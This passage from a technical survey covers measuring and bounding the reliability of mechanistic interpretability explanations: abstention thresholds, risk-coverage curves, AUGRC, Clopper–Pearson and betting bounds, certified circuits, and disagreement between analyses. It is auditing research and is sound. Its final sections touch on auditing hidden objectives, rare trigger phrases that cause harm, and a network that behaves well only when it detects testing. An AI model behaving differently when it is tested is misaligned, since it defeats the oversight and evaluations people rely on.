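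Recalibrating with labels can make a bad score look much better than it is. After the researchers fitted Platt scaling on a random half of the samples for Qwen3-8B, the ECE of self-report on the other half fell from 0.58 to 0.01. But its AUROC on that oracle was 0.52, so it barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The rescaled score gave every answer about the same 41% chance of being correct, which the auditor could have estimated by counting the correct answers in the labeled half.

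The repair also failed to carry over to new words. When the researchers fitted the same scaling on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE of self-report was still 0.22, and that of log probability was 0.13 instead of 0.02. The 300 samples for each word share one model under study, and some words are much easier than others. With the agreement score, the Qwen3-8B oracle found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. A random split puts samples of every word in both halves, so it doesn't test the scaling on new words. The size of the effect is uncertain, because this was a single split and the scaling carried over to new words fairly well on Qwen3.6-27B. But the split by word is the relevant one for auditors, who always want to use the score on a secret that nobody has labelled.

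The hardest case is an auditor who has neither candidates nor labels, such as one searching for a hidden objective of unknown kind. Torrielli and colleagues recommend the agreement score at its default setting for this case. They argue that good ranking matters more than calibration here, since the auditor can check the most confident answers by hand and work downwards. This is sensible for a search, but it doesn't produce a risk-coverage curve, because nobody can count errors without knowing some right answers. The auditor could use the error rate from the secret-word game, but that would assume an oracle is as reliable about objectives as about single words, which no one has shown. Text inversion also becomes harder to detect outside the game. If a clue to the objective appears in the text, an oracle can give the right answer without reading anything deeper than the text, and a score that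 predicts right answers will rank it highly.

The ranking of the methods will probably hold for similar oracles, because forced choice stayed ahead of the free-text methods in at least 98% of random resamples of the words, prompts and questions. However, all four oracles share the same training recipe, and all the secrets are single words.

### Confidence in an answer and the quality of its explanation

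The available evidence is mostly against scoring a model's explanation of its own prediction by the confidence of that prediction, although this score needs no extra computation. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, compared it with a classifier trained to score explanations. They studied feature-importance explanations, which give each input feature a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. These explanations describe how the output depends on the input, not how the model's internal parts work, so the results apply to circuits only by analogy.

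Their system has a predictor f, an explainer e and a rejector, which gives each explanation a quality score φ:

output = prediction and explanation if φ ≥ τ, otherwise nothing

The system withholds the prediction along with the explanation, on the argument that a user shouldn't rely on a decision nobody can properly explain. In mechanistic work, researchers would withhold only the claim about the network.

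To train the rejector, which they call REX, the researchers collect explanations that people have marked as good or bad. A simple classifier learns to predict each mark from the explanation's feature scores and two automatic measurements, faithfulness (whether the features with high scores drive the prediction) and stability (whether the explainer would give conflicting explanations for the same prediction). People can also flag individual features whose scores look wrong, and the researchers use these flags to generate extra training examples by slightly changing the scores that shouldn't affect the verdict. They suggest setting τ so that the number of rejected cases matches what human experts can handle, or the rejection rate equals the share of bad explanations in the training data.

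They tested REX on five datasets. Two were medical: a synthetic cancer registry, used to predict whether a patient needs surgery, and brain recordings, used to tell sleep from waking. The other three were the standard benchmarks adult, compas and celeba. They trained on 40% of the explanations, tuned on 10% and tested on the remaining 50%, repeating this ten times. REX's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on the cancer data to 0.99 on compas.

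On the sleep data, prediction confidence had an AUROC of 0.24, so more certain predictions tended to have worse explanations. Reversing the score would have given 0.76, almost the same as REX's 0.77, but nobody could have known to reverse it without labels. On the cancer data, confidence had an AUROC of 0.62, so the direction of the relationship differed between the two datasets. A model can be accurate and confident because it has found a shortcut, and its explanation will then look bad because it relies on the wrong features.

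The comparison somewhat favors REX. In these experiments, a formula, not people, marked the explanations. An explanation counted as good only if it was outside the least faithful 10%, outside the least stable 10%, and plausible by clinical guidelines or similar criteria. REX received the faithfulness and stability values as inputs, so it had two of the three factors that determined the mark it had to predict.

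A second experiment used real human ratings. The researchers trained a model to estimate the chance that a shot in football becomes a goal, generated explanations for 1,050 shots, and had five people rate each explanation. They dropped careless raters and explanations on which the raters disagreed, and counted explanations with an average rating below 3 out of 5 as low quality. REX's AUROC was 0.64, against 0.46 for prediction confidence, so REX was clearly better but still ranked the explanations only weakly.

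These raters judged whether an explanation made sense to someone who knows football, not whether it matched the model. If a model estimates goals from something absurd, a faithful explanation will look absurd too, and a rejector trained on such ratings will learn to withhold it, even though it reveals an unexpected mechanism. Scores for mechanistic claims should therefore come from intervention tests.

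Brom and Weigang reached a similar conclusion about confidence in December 2026. They ranked the words of a request by how much removing each one changed the model's decision, then removed the words in that order and recorded how quickly the decision's probability fell. If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall early. In one open model, the rank correlation between confidence and faithfulness was 0.38 before fine-tuning on the task and −0.25 afterward.

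Two of the fine-tuned model's decisions on Portuguese requests illustrate the problem. One, made with a probability of 0.997, rested almost entirely on a single word, and the ranking was informative because it identified that word. Another had a probability of 0.9999, but the ranking was nearly worthless because several words carried the same evidence, so removing any one word left the decision unchanged. A more thorough ranking, which considers every combination of words, gave positive correlations of 0.20 to 0.25 in all four tests on the open models. Brom and Weigang consider these correlations too weak for choosing explanations and recommend measuring faithfulness for each decision instead.

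*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that language models' confidence ratings predicted how faithful their explanations were, though not whether their answers were correct. This pattern was consistent across the leading commercial models and absent in smaller open ones. The models explained their own answers in words and rated their confidence as high, medium or low. The paper measured faithfulness by how much an explanation helped someone predict the model's behaviour. Explanations at every confidence level helped on average, and the models seldom chose "low", so the results for low confidence are uncertain.

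The three studies use different kinds of explanation and different tests, so they don't directly contradict one another. Together they suggest that the link between confidence and faithfulness can be positive, absent or negative depending on the model and the measure. A researcher who wants to select explanations by confidence should therefore first estimate the AUROC of confidence on explanations that have passed or failed intervention tests.

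### Abstaining on parts of a circuit

Every selector so far accepts or rejects an explanation as a whole. *Certified Circuits* abstains on individual components instead. It addresses the problem that a small change to the set of example inputs can alter the circuit that a search finds. The method works with any search procedure:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the search on what is left.
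2. Repeat this 1,000 times and record how often each component ends up in the circuit.
3. If that share is above a threshold τ, certify the component as in. If the share of runs without it is above τ, certify it as out. Otherwise abstain.

The certified circuit contains only the components certified as in. A component that appears in 99% of runs stays and one that appears in 70% doesn't. This is the same idea as the agreement score for oracles, with the random deletions in place of random answers. It also comes with a guarantee. With 99.9% confidence, no certified decision would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

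r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With the settings used for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the ratio is 1.17 and r is 1, so the guarantee covers only one edit, though the method supports up to 59 edits on larger datasets.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the uncertified circuits' accuracy on three language tasks with 38% to 75% fewer connections. In an image classifier, certified circuits for single classes, such as "African crocodile", gave the right class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits about twice the size. Many of the components on which the method abstained responded to things that merely accompany the object, such as the hands and wrists in pictures of digital watches.

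However, higher accuracy does not clearly make an explanation better. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs, the full network was right on 7% of the pictures and the certified circuits on 94%, so the two must have disagreed on most of them. Each circuit was also tested only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. These results show that the method isolates components that favour the class, but not that the circuit reproduces what the network does, which is what selective risk measures.

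Abstaining on components makes the circuit less complete, but the claim still covers every input of the stated kind. A report could abstain on both components and inputs by first certifying the circuit, then scoring inputs to decide where to assert it. The certificate would ensure that the explanation doesn't depend on one or two examples, but intervention tests would still have to show where it holds.

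### Setting the threshold

The studies above suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to publish a threshold.

1. **Split the data by group.** Prompts that share a template, a secret word or a model under study should all go into the same part. Three parts are enough: one to fit the score, one to set the threshold and one to report results.
2. **Fit the score on the first part.** It may use agreement between runs, automatic measurements or a trained rejector, but not the intervention tests that will later count as passes and failures.
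3. **Check the ranking on the second part.** If the AUROC is close to 0.5, no threshold will help, and the researcher should report one figure at full coverage or look for another score.
4. **Rescale the score if someone will read it as a probability.** This also uses the second part. It is unnecessary if the score only sorts explanations.
5. **Set the threshold on the second part.** The researcher can choose it from a ceiling on risk, from the costs of errors and checks, or from the number of cases that people can review.
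6. **Freeze everything and run the third part once.** The published coverage and selective risk come from this part only.

The threshold chosen in the fifth step needs a safety margin, and statistical bounds can set its size. Brom and Weigang tested the choice without a margin, which is the loosest threshold whose measured error rate still meets the risk ceiling. Wherever the ceiling was a real constraint, this threshold exceeded it in 39% to 53% of repeated trials. This happens because the search stops just where the measured rate reaches the ceiling, so the true rate is about as likely to be above it as below.

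As an invented example, suppose the second part has 100 prompts and the ceiling on risk is 10%. A threshold of 0.7 accepts 60 prompts with six failures, which exactly meets the ceiling. A threshold of 0.8 accepts 45 with two failures, or about 4%. A cautious researcher chooses 0.8. On the third part, which has 150 new prompts, this threshold accepts 66, of which five fail. The researcher publishes 44% coverage at 7.6% selective risk. The increase from 4% is to be expected, because the threshold was chosen partly for its low risk on the second part.

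A threshold is also less reliable when later inputs differ from the data used to set it. Brom and Weigang set thresholds for a commercial model on English requests, aiming for 95% accuracy among the accepted answers, and then applied them to the same requests in 51 other language versions. The model met the target in eight of them. Ordinary typing errors also caused it to miss the target. In a simulated stream where such errors rose and fell over time, a system that kept updating its estimate of accuracy at each confidence level still missed the target in 51% of periods. Resetting the threshold on fresh labels in every period reduced this to about 1%, but required labels for about a third of the items.

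Updating the network matters as much for an explanation as introducing a new kind of prompt. When the vendor updated the commercial model, the new version made the same decision on about 99% of requests, but the part of the request with the largest effect on the decision changed in 9% to 10% of them. Accuracy tests would barely have detected the update. Researchers should therefore repeat at least the last step of the procedure, with new intervention tests, whenever the network, the explanation method or the mix of inputs changes. If the risk has risen above the ceiling, they should set a new threshold.

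## Drawing the curve and bounding its error

After freezing the selector and running the intervention tests on the last part of the data, the researcher has a table with one row per input, showing its confidence score and whether the explanation failed. To draw the curve, the researcher sorts the rows by score and computes coverage and selective risk at each one, as in the ten-input table in the background section.

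Inputs with the same score have to enter the curve together, because no threshold can separate them. Otherwise the curve depends on the order of rows in the file. An agreement score based on 20 answers takes at most 20 values, so its curve has at most 20 points. The oracle that wrote "100" on essentially every sample has a curve with one point, at full coverage.

The curve is least reliable at its left end. Among the first ten inputs, a single failure changes the risk by at least ten percentage points, even if the full table has thousands of rows.

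### AURC and AUGRC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. In the ten-input example, with failures at ranks 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ten values of selective risk average 0.15.

This average gives some failures far more weight than others. A failure at rank r raises the selective risk at r and at every later rank, so with n inputs it adds

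(1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/n) / n

to the area. With ten inputs, that is 0.29 for a failure at rank 1, 0.08 at rank 5 and 0.01 at rank 10. Moving the failure at rank 5 to rank 1 would raise the AURC from 0.15 to 0.36, although the explanation still fails on four inputs. For large samples, Zhou and colleagues show that the weight of a failure is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 for an input in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the edge of the top 1%, and it has no upper limit.

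Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. In their CIFAR-10 example, one method classified more images correctly than another and also ranked its errors better, yet had the worse AURC. That method made 446 errors, but a few very confident ones accounted for most of the penalty, and the images behind those were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Similarly, in an intervention test, a swap that happens to put the network in a very unusual state could count as a failure on the most confident prompt and account for most of the area under the curve.

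Their alternative replaces selective risk with generalized risk:

generalized risk = coverage × selective risk

This is the share of all inputs, covered or not, on which the researcher asserts the explanation and it fails. It never falls as coverage grows. The area under this curve is the AUGRC, and it follows from two familiar numbers, the accuracy at full coverage (acc) and the AUROC of the score:

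AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

The second term is the area that would remain with a perfect ranking, and the first is the cost of ranking failures too high. For the ten inputs, acc is 0.6 and AUROC is 0.92, so the AUGRC is 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10. Moving the failure from rank 5 to rank 1 raises it only to 0.14. (Averaging the ten values of generalized risk gives 0.12 instead of 0.10. The gap comes from the small sample and vanishes as the number of inputs grows.)

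The choice of area metric can change which method looks best. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

We can also use the formula to compare the activation oracle's confidence methods on Qwen3-8B. Torrielli and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC but not AUGRC, so we calculated the last three columns ourselves.

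| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Ranking term | Accuracy term | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 64.6% | 0.940 | 0.014 | 0.063 | 0.076 |
| Agreement, default randomness | 40.2% | 0.829 | 0.041 | 0.179 | 0.220 |
| Self-report | 41.4% | 0.516 | 0.117 | 0.172 | 0.289 |

An AUGRC of 0.076 means that, averaged over all thresholds, the selector accepts wrong answers on 7.6% of the samples. About four fifths of the gap between forced choice and agreement comes from the accuracy term, so forced choice wins mainly because it finds more of the secret words, and less because it ranks its answers better. Self-report is barely better than a random score, which would have an AUGRC of ½(1 − 0.414), or 0.293.

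The area under the curve doesn't show the failure rate at the threshold the researcher uses. Suppose one explanation is right on 90% of inputs but has an uninformative score, while another is right on only 68.4% but its score ranks every failure last. Both have an AUGRC of 0.05. The first fails on 10% of covered inputs at both 60% and full coverage, while the second fails on none at 60% coverage and almost 32% at full coverage.

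Traub and colleagues therefore use areas to compare methods in general. For a particular application, such as telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong, they consider selective risk at the chosen threshold the informative number. A report on a mechanistic explanation nearly always concerns a particular application, so it should begin with the operating point, meaning the threshold with its coverage and selective risk.

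### Bounding the risk at a fixed threshold

The measured risk at the operating point is only an estimate. If the tests are independent and each covered input either passes or fails, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, which gives an exact upper bound. With k failures among m covered inputs, the bound is the failure rate b that solves

sum over j from 0 to k of C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

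where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of m. If the true rate were b, a result this good or better would occur with probability δ. The usual name for this is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe it as the tightest possible in this setting. With no failures it simplifies to 1 − δ^(1/m), which is close to 3/m when δ is 0.05.

For 300 covered inputs, the one-sided 95% bounds are:

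| Failures | Measured risk | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

Small samples give much looser bounds. In the previous section's invented example, five of the 66 accepted prompts failed, and the ceiling was 10%. The upper bound on the risk is about 15%, so the result doesn't establish that the risk is below the ceiling. At the same failure rate, that would take a little over 400 accepted prompts.

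Hoeffding's inequality, a common textbook bound, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) to the measured risk, however low that risk is. For 300 covered inputs without a failure, it gives 7.1%, seven times the exact bound. Unlike the exact bound, it also works when the loss on each input is a fraction, for example when a researcher averages several tests per prompt. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compared both with a newer "betting" bound, which also handles fractions and came close to the exact bound.

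### Thresholds chosen on the same data

The exact bound is valid for a threshold that the researcher fixed before seeing the results. A researcher who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the most favourable one is more likely to report a bound that is too low. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so if the 20 were independent, at least one would be too low 64% of the time. Real thresholds share most of their inputs, so the actual chance is smaller, but it is still above 5%.

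Brom and Weigang's trials showed that choosing a threshold without any bound is worse. Zhou and Wang found the same in simulations with 200 calibration inputs and a 5% risk ceiling. The true risk exceeded the ceiling in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. On real data from detectors of faulty machines and of AI-generated images, the risk exceeded the ceiling in up to 68% of random splits when thresholds were chosen this way, and in at most 2% when they were chosen using the exact bound, corrected for the number of thresholds.

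One remedy is to compute the bound on data that was not used to choose the threshold, as in the three-part split described earlier. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls this "dev-then-cal". The other remedy is to use the same data for both steps but fix a grid of K thresholds in advance and compute each bound with δ/K in place of δ. All K bounds then hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the researcher can safely pick any threshold on the grid. With 20 thresholds and 300 covered inputs, this correction raises the bound from 1.0% to 2.0% if no inputs fail and from 2.6% to 3.9% if three fail. The two remedies can need about the same amount of data. If no inputs fail, 600 covered inputs with the correction give a bound of 1.0%, and so do 300 that the researcher held back.

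Geifman and El-Yaniv's "selection with guaranteed risk" procedure keeps the correction small by trying few thresholds. It starts in the middle of the ranked inputs. If the bound there is below the ceiling, it moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. With 5,000 inputs it needs only 13 steps, so each bound uses δ/13. This procedure produced the CIFAR-10 result in the background section, with a ceiling of 1% and δ set to 0.001. The final threshold had a measured risk of 0.79% and a bound of 0.99%. With a ceiling of 5%, coverage rose to 96%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) applies the procedure to decide which identifications of molecules from mass spectra to accept.

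Learn then Test, a more general framework from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, tests the hypothesis that the risk is too high at each candidate threshold. It keeps only the thresholds where it can reject that hypothesis after correcting for the number of tests. Zhou and Wang follow this approach and divide δ by the total number of candidates. This seems the safer choice, because in a binary search the next threshold tested depends on the data.

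The guarantee requires a large sample. With 200 calibration inputs, 200 candidate thresholds and δ = 0.1, Zhou and Wang calculate that certifying a 5% ceiling takes at least 149 covered inputs with no failures. A 10% ceiling takes 73. With 100 prompts, a common size in circuit studies, the same correction makes a 5% ceiling impossible to certify even if every prompt passes. The researcher can then test fewer thresholds, run more prompts or accept a higher ceiling.

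Newer methods offer different guarantees, and a report should state which one it gives. *ShiftGuard* (2026) keeps the strong form: the chosen threshold meets the ceiling with high probability over the draw of calibration data. It corrects for every combination of method, threshold and amount of calibration data. *SIFT* (2026) gives the same form of guarantee for a detector that checks whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful, which is close to the use proposed here.

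*LEC* (2025) bounds the risk only on average over calibration sets. The average could be 10%, for example, if the risk were 5% for nine calibration sets in ten and 55% for the tenth. The guarantee in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) holds only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity. The paper warns against presenting it as anything stronger and recommends checking it on repeated splits.

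Selective risk can fall as well as rise when the threshold loosens, which violates the assumptions of some older methods. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) derives guarantees that allow for this. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) adds a second threshold, which determines how many possible answers to give for each accepted input. With this method, an oracle could return "moon or star" where it would otherwise have to abstain.

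All of these guarantees assume that later inputs resemble the calibration data. Zhou and Wang tested what happens when they don't by calibrating on some groups and testing on others. In simulations, the certified rules exceeded their ceilings in 9% to 30% of trials, although the guarantee allowed at most 10%. With the image detector and a 20% ceiling, the exact bound never failed when the new image generators in the test set included at most one of the three hardest, but it always failed when they included all three. Setting the threshold by the hardest calibration group mostly fixed this in the simulations, but at a 10% ceiling coverage fell from 62% to 2%. For a mechanistic explanation, the groups could be prompt templates, and a bound calibrated on nine templates may not hold for a tenth.

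Selective risk also leaves the uncovered inputs out entirely, while some certificates charge for them. Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, study explanations that consist of typical patterns, such as a recurring group of atoms in molecules of one class. They use "coverage" for the share of the class that lies close to some pattern in the network's internal representation. Their bound on the information that the explanation loses is

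L² × (average squared distance to the nearest pattern, counting uncovered cases as zero) + ¼(1 − coverage)

where L limits how fast the network's score can change with distance. A score between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, so each uncovered case counts as if the explanation gave no information about it. Abstaining therefore replaces a case's error with the worst possible charge instead of removing it from the account.

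### Certified Interventional Fidelity

The binomial bounds assume that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. In practice, researchers watch the results as they arrive, stop when the evidence looks good enough, and look for more failures after finding one. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals for intervention tests that remain valid under all of these habits.

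The method starts with a declaration of what the researcher wants to estimate, the estimand. It consists of a distribution of inputs D, a distribution of interventions Π, and a score Y between 0 and 1:

θ = average of Y(X, I), with input X drawn from D and intervention I drawn from Π

If the explanation is a simpler model of the network, Y is 1 when the two disagree after matching interventions, and fidelity is 1 − θ. Interchange intervention accuracy is one such measure of fidelity. If the explanation is a circuit, Y is the share of the clean behaviour that patching the circuit restores, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

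A confidence sequence then replaces the usual interval. It gives a new interval after every test, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals contain θ at once. The researcher can therefore check the results after any test and stop at any point. In the simplest construction, the interval after test n has an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over infinitely many tests. Allowing repeated looks makes the intervals wider. After 2,000 tests, the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for an interval that allows only one look.

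A second construction works like a series of bets, and gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For every candidate value v of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that v is wrong. After each test, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(Y − v)

where λ is the bet, between −½ and ½, which may depend only on earlier results. If v is the true average, the game is fair, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher therefore discards any v for which it does. Suppose an explanation passes every test and the candidate risk is 10%. The largest bet multiplies the capital by 1.05 each time, so it passes 20 after 62 tests. In Asiaee's experiments, comparing a network with itself took 64 tests to certify a fidelity of at least 90%. The simple construction needed 889.

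The third part of the method lets the researcher search for failures without distorting the estimate. Suppose difficult swaps make up 10% of Π and half of them fail, while all other swaps pass. The true risk is then 5%. A researcher who draws difficult swaps half of the time will see 25% of the tests fail. To correct for this, the researcher weights each result by its probability under Π divided by its probability under the actual sampling. A difficult swap gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 25% × 0.2 = 5%. Asiaee keeps the weights from growing too large by drawing a fixed share of the tests from Π itself.

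The first experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits (MNIST). The explanations were reduced versions of the network that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. For each test, Asiaee took two images, swapped each retained unit's value with probability p in both networks, and checked whether the networks still gave the same answer. The table shows the results for versions that kept 256 units.

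| How the reduced network was made | Fidelity, p = 0.1 | Fidelity, p = 0.5 | Tests to certify 90% at p = 0.1: simple | Tests to certify 90% at p = 0.1: betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge units | 0.984 | 0.559 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Remove units at random | 0.954 | 0.521 | 3,549 | 249 |

Strengthening the interventions from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 lowered the best fidelity from 0.990 to 0.689, and none of the reduced networks reached 90%. Each fidelity is correct for its own Π. The choice of loss also mattered at p = 0.5, where one explanation had a fidelity of 0.674 when Asiaee counted disagreements and 0.578 with a measure based on KL divergence. At p = 0.2 and below, the intervals for the different measures overlapped.

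The bottom row shows that removing half of the units at random also gave a certified fidelity above 90% at p = 0.1, so passing that threshold is weak evidence that someone chose the right units. Certifying the difference between two explanations on the same tests is more informative. At p = 0.5, merging units had a disagreement rate 3.3 percentage points lower than random removal. The betting interval was narrow enough to confirm this difference (±1.6 points), but the simple interval was too wide (±6.7 points).

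The weighted sampling did not save tests. To show that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 70%, a sampler that concentrated on units with past failures needed a median of 118 tests, compared with 88 for ordinary sampling. To certify a fidelity of at least 90% for an explanation whose fidelity was about 92%, it needed a median of 3,800, compared with 1,217. Each median comes from only five runs. The weights are still useful because researchers search for failures anyway, and their averages would be wrong without the weights.

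The second experiment tested circuits in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads restored between 95.9% and 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average. After 2,000 tests, the betting interval was about ±0.5 percentage points and the simple one ±7. Certifying 90% recovery took 102 tests for the 13-head circuit and 110 for the 3-head circuit, while certifying 95% took 357 and 840. Most of the effect therefore comes from very few heads.

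Asiaee distinguishes estimation from identification, and the method addresses only estimation. A narrow interval around θ doesn't show that the score captures the mechanism, or that Π contains the interventions that would expose a wrong explanation. The guarantee also covers only one estimand chosen in advance, so a researcher who scans K circuits and reports the best has to use δ/K for each.

These experiments did not involve abstention, but adding it is straightforward. If D contains only inputs that a frozen selector accepts, and Y is 1 for a failed test, then θ is the selective risk. A researcher could then run a confidence sequence at the operating point and stop testing as soon as the upper limit falls below the ceiling.

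### When defensible analyses disagree

An interval measures how much a result would vary with a new sample of tests, but not how much it would vary if another competent researcher had made different choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured this second kind of variation for circuits, also using GPT-2 small and the same task about Mary and John.

The motivation comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. A circuit is an obvious candidate for such evidence, but a filing is of little use if a second analyst with the same model and software would file something incompatible.

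Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance and varied seven choices: the search objective, the replacement for components outside the circuit, the source of corrupted prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt wording and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed on the software library's standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit passed the threshold rule. A fixed script turned each of the remaining 7,561 circuits into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour happens and how many components it involves.

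Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is in the early layers and spread over many components. The next most common, from 28.5%, was that it is in the late layers and in few components. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their connections. Whether one circuit got a prompt right hardly predicted whether another would (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

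The headline disagreement rate partly reflects circuit size, which varied from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of the same size, and with size left out of the statement, the rate falls to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search does better than chance. The 27.1% rate is the fairer measure of disagreement about where a behaviour happens, but it is still far too high for an analyst to treat the location as settled.

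Standardising the evaluation metric had the largest effect, but it reduced the 73.2% only to 59.4%. Each of the other choices accounted for about three percentage points or less, and the random seed, which determined the sample of prompts, accounted for only 0.1. Since a confidence interval reflects variation between samples of prompts, it would have missed nearly all of the disagreement. Asiaee can therefore measure a circuit's recovery to within half a percentage point on a task where defensible methods don't agree on the circuit.

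The study covers one model and one task. A replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, was registered but had not been run when Mahale posted the paper in August 2026. The surviving analyses are also unbalanced, because 52% of them come from one of the four metrics.

Mahale proposes a standard of evidence that regulators could apply. The filer lists every defensible setting, with a citation for each, and publishes the code that turns circuits into claims. The claim is "filable" at tolerance α if the most common claim accounts for at least 1 − α of the analyses. A tolerance of 20% requires an 80% share. The circuits reached 41%, and even the simplest statement, with only two possible versions, reached 73%.

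A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which setting is right, which is an advantage. But methods with a common flaw can agree on a wrong claim. The filer also writes the list of settings and could leave out the inconvenient ones. The standard would be harder to game if the regulator or a standards body kept the list.

Researchers can show this spread by drawing thin grey curves behind the main risk-coverage curve, one for each combination of settings. For each curve, they would repeat the whole procedure, including the circuit search and the fitting of the selector. The statistical bound belongs around the main curve only. The grey curves don't form a confidence interval, because somebody chose the settings rather than sampling them at random. Mahale computes no p-values across the settings for the same reason.

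The text can give both kinds of uncertainty at the operating point, as in this example with invented numbers: "At 80% coverage, the explanation failed on 25 of 500 covered inputs, a selective risk of 5% (one-sided 95% upper bound 6.9%). Across 48 defensible settings, the risk at the same coverage ranged from 3% to 19%, and 31 of the 48 supported the same claim." The first sentence alone would suggest a well-established result, but only 65% of the analyses agree, which falls short of Mahale's standard at a 20% tolerance.

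Researchers should also break these figures down by circuit size. In Mahale's pooled data, the circuits looked less stable than random ones, but they looked more stable when compared with random circuits of the same size.

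## What the unexplained inputs can hide

A tight bound on selective risk gives no information about the inputs on which the researcher abstains. The network still has to respond when users send those inputs, and it may behave much worse on them than on the rest. The overall rate of harm can therefore be high even when the error rate on the covered inputs is low.

### From a wrong explanation to a harmful output

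Selective risk measures how often an explanation is wrong, not how often the network does harm. The explanation of the small "and" network in the background section failed six of 32 tests, but none of those failures would hurt anyone. Researchers can also understand a harmful behaviour very well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of how networks store features, describes a classifier that guesses people's professions. Gender predicted the answer perfectly in its training data, so the classifier unfairly relied on gender. Researchers traced its decisions to 67 features of a small language model, and a person who read them judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. This explanation was good enough to guide a repair. Switching off those 55 features raised accuracy on the worst-served group from 24% to 76%, while switching off 55 random features had no effect.

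A coverage figure therefore bears on safety only if the explanation, where it is right, rules out harm. An example would be the claim that a customer-service model reveals account details only after a certain component has matched the user's passcode. Let c be coverage, r the selective risk, and u the rate of harm on the unexplained inputs. Splitting all inputs into covered and unexplained ones gives

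P(harm) = c · P(harm on a covered input) + (1 − c) · u

Harm can occur on a covered input only if the explanation is wrong there, so the probability on the right is at most r:

P(harm) ≤ c·r + (1 − c)·u

If coverage is 95% and selective risk r is 0.1%, the covered inputs contribute at most 0.095%. If nobody has tested the unexplained inputs, u could be 100%, and the bound is 5.1%. Reducing r to zero would lower it only to 5%. Testing a random sample of the unexplained inputs lowers the bound far more, as long as none of the outputs is harmful.

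| Unexplained inputs tested, none harmful | 95% upper bound on u | Bound on P(harm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.11% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.10% |

After about 1,000 tests, most of the bound comes from the covered inputs, and testing more of the unexplained ones barely lowers it.

The value of r is normally an upper bound from a sample too. Bounding r and u at 95% confidence each guarantees only 90% confidence that both bounds hold. For a joint confidence of 95%, each bound needs 97.5%, which takes about 3,700 covered inputs on which the explanation never fails. With 1,000 harmless unexplained inputs, the total is still about 0.11%. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that intervention tests catch every covered input on which the explanation is wrong, but a wrong explanation can pass a test by accident.

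Plain behavioural testing gives a similar bound. If someone runs the network on 2,700 random inputs, whether or not the explanation covers them, and finds no harmful output, the rate of harmful outputs is below about 0.11% at 95% confidence. This takes less work, because it uses fewer than the 4,700 inputs above and needs no explanation.

An explanation is worth the extra effort if it supports a conclusion that output tests cannot. It could apply to inputs too rare to appear in a sample, if the evidence for it is a proof or a deliberate search for failures rather than another random sample. It could also reveal a problem that testers would miss, such as a network that behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

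### Rare triggers and chosen inputs

Neither 5.1% nor 0.11% is low enough to rule out a rare trigger. Suppose a phrase that makes the network do harm appears in one in 100,000 unexplained inputs. A random sample of 1,000 will miss it 99% of the time, and ruling it out would take about 300,000 tests with only harmless results. The 0.11% bound still holds on average, but a system that answers ten million requests a day could give up to 11,000 harmful answers daily without exceeding it.

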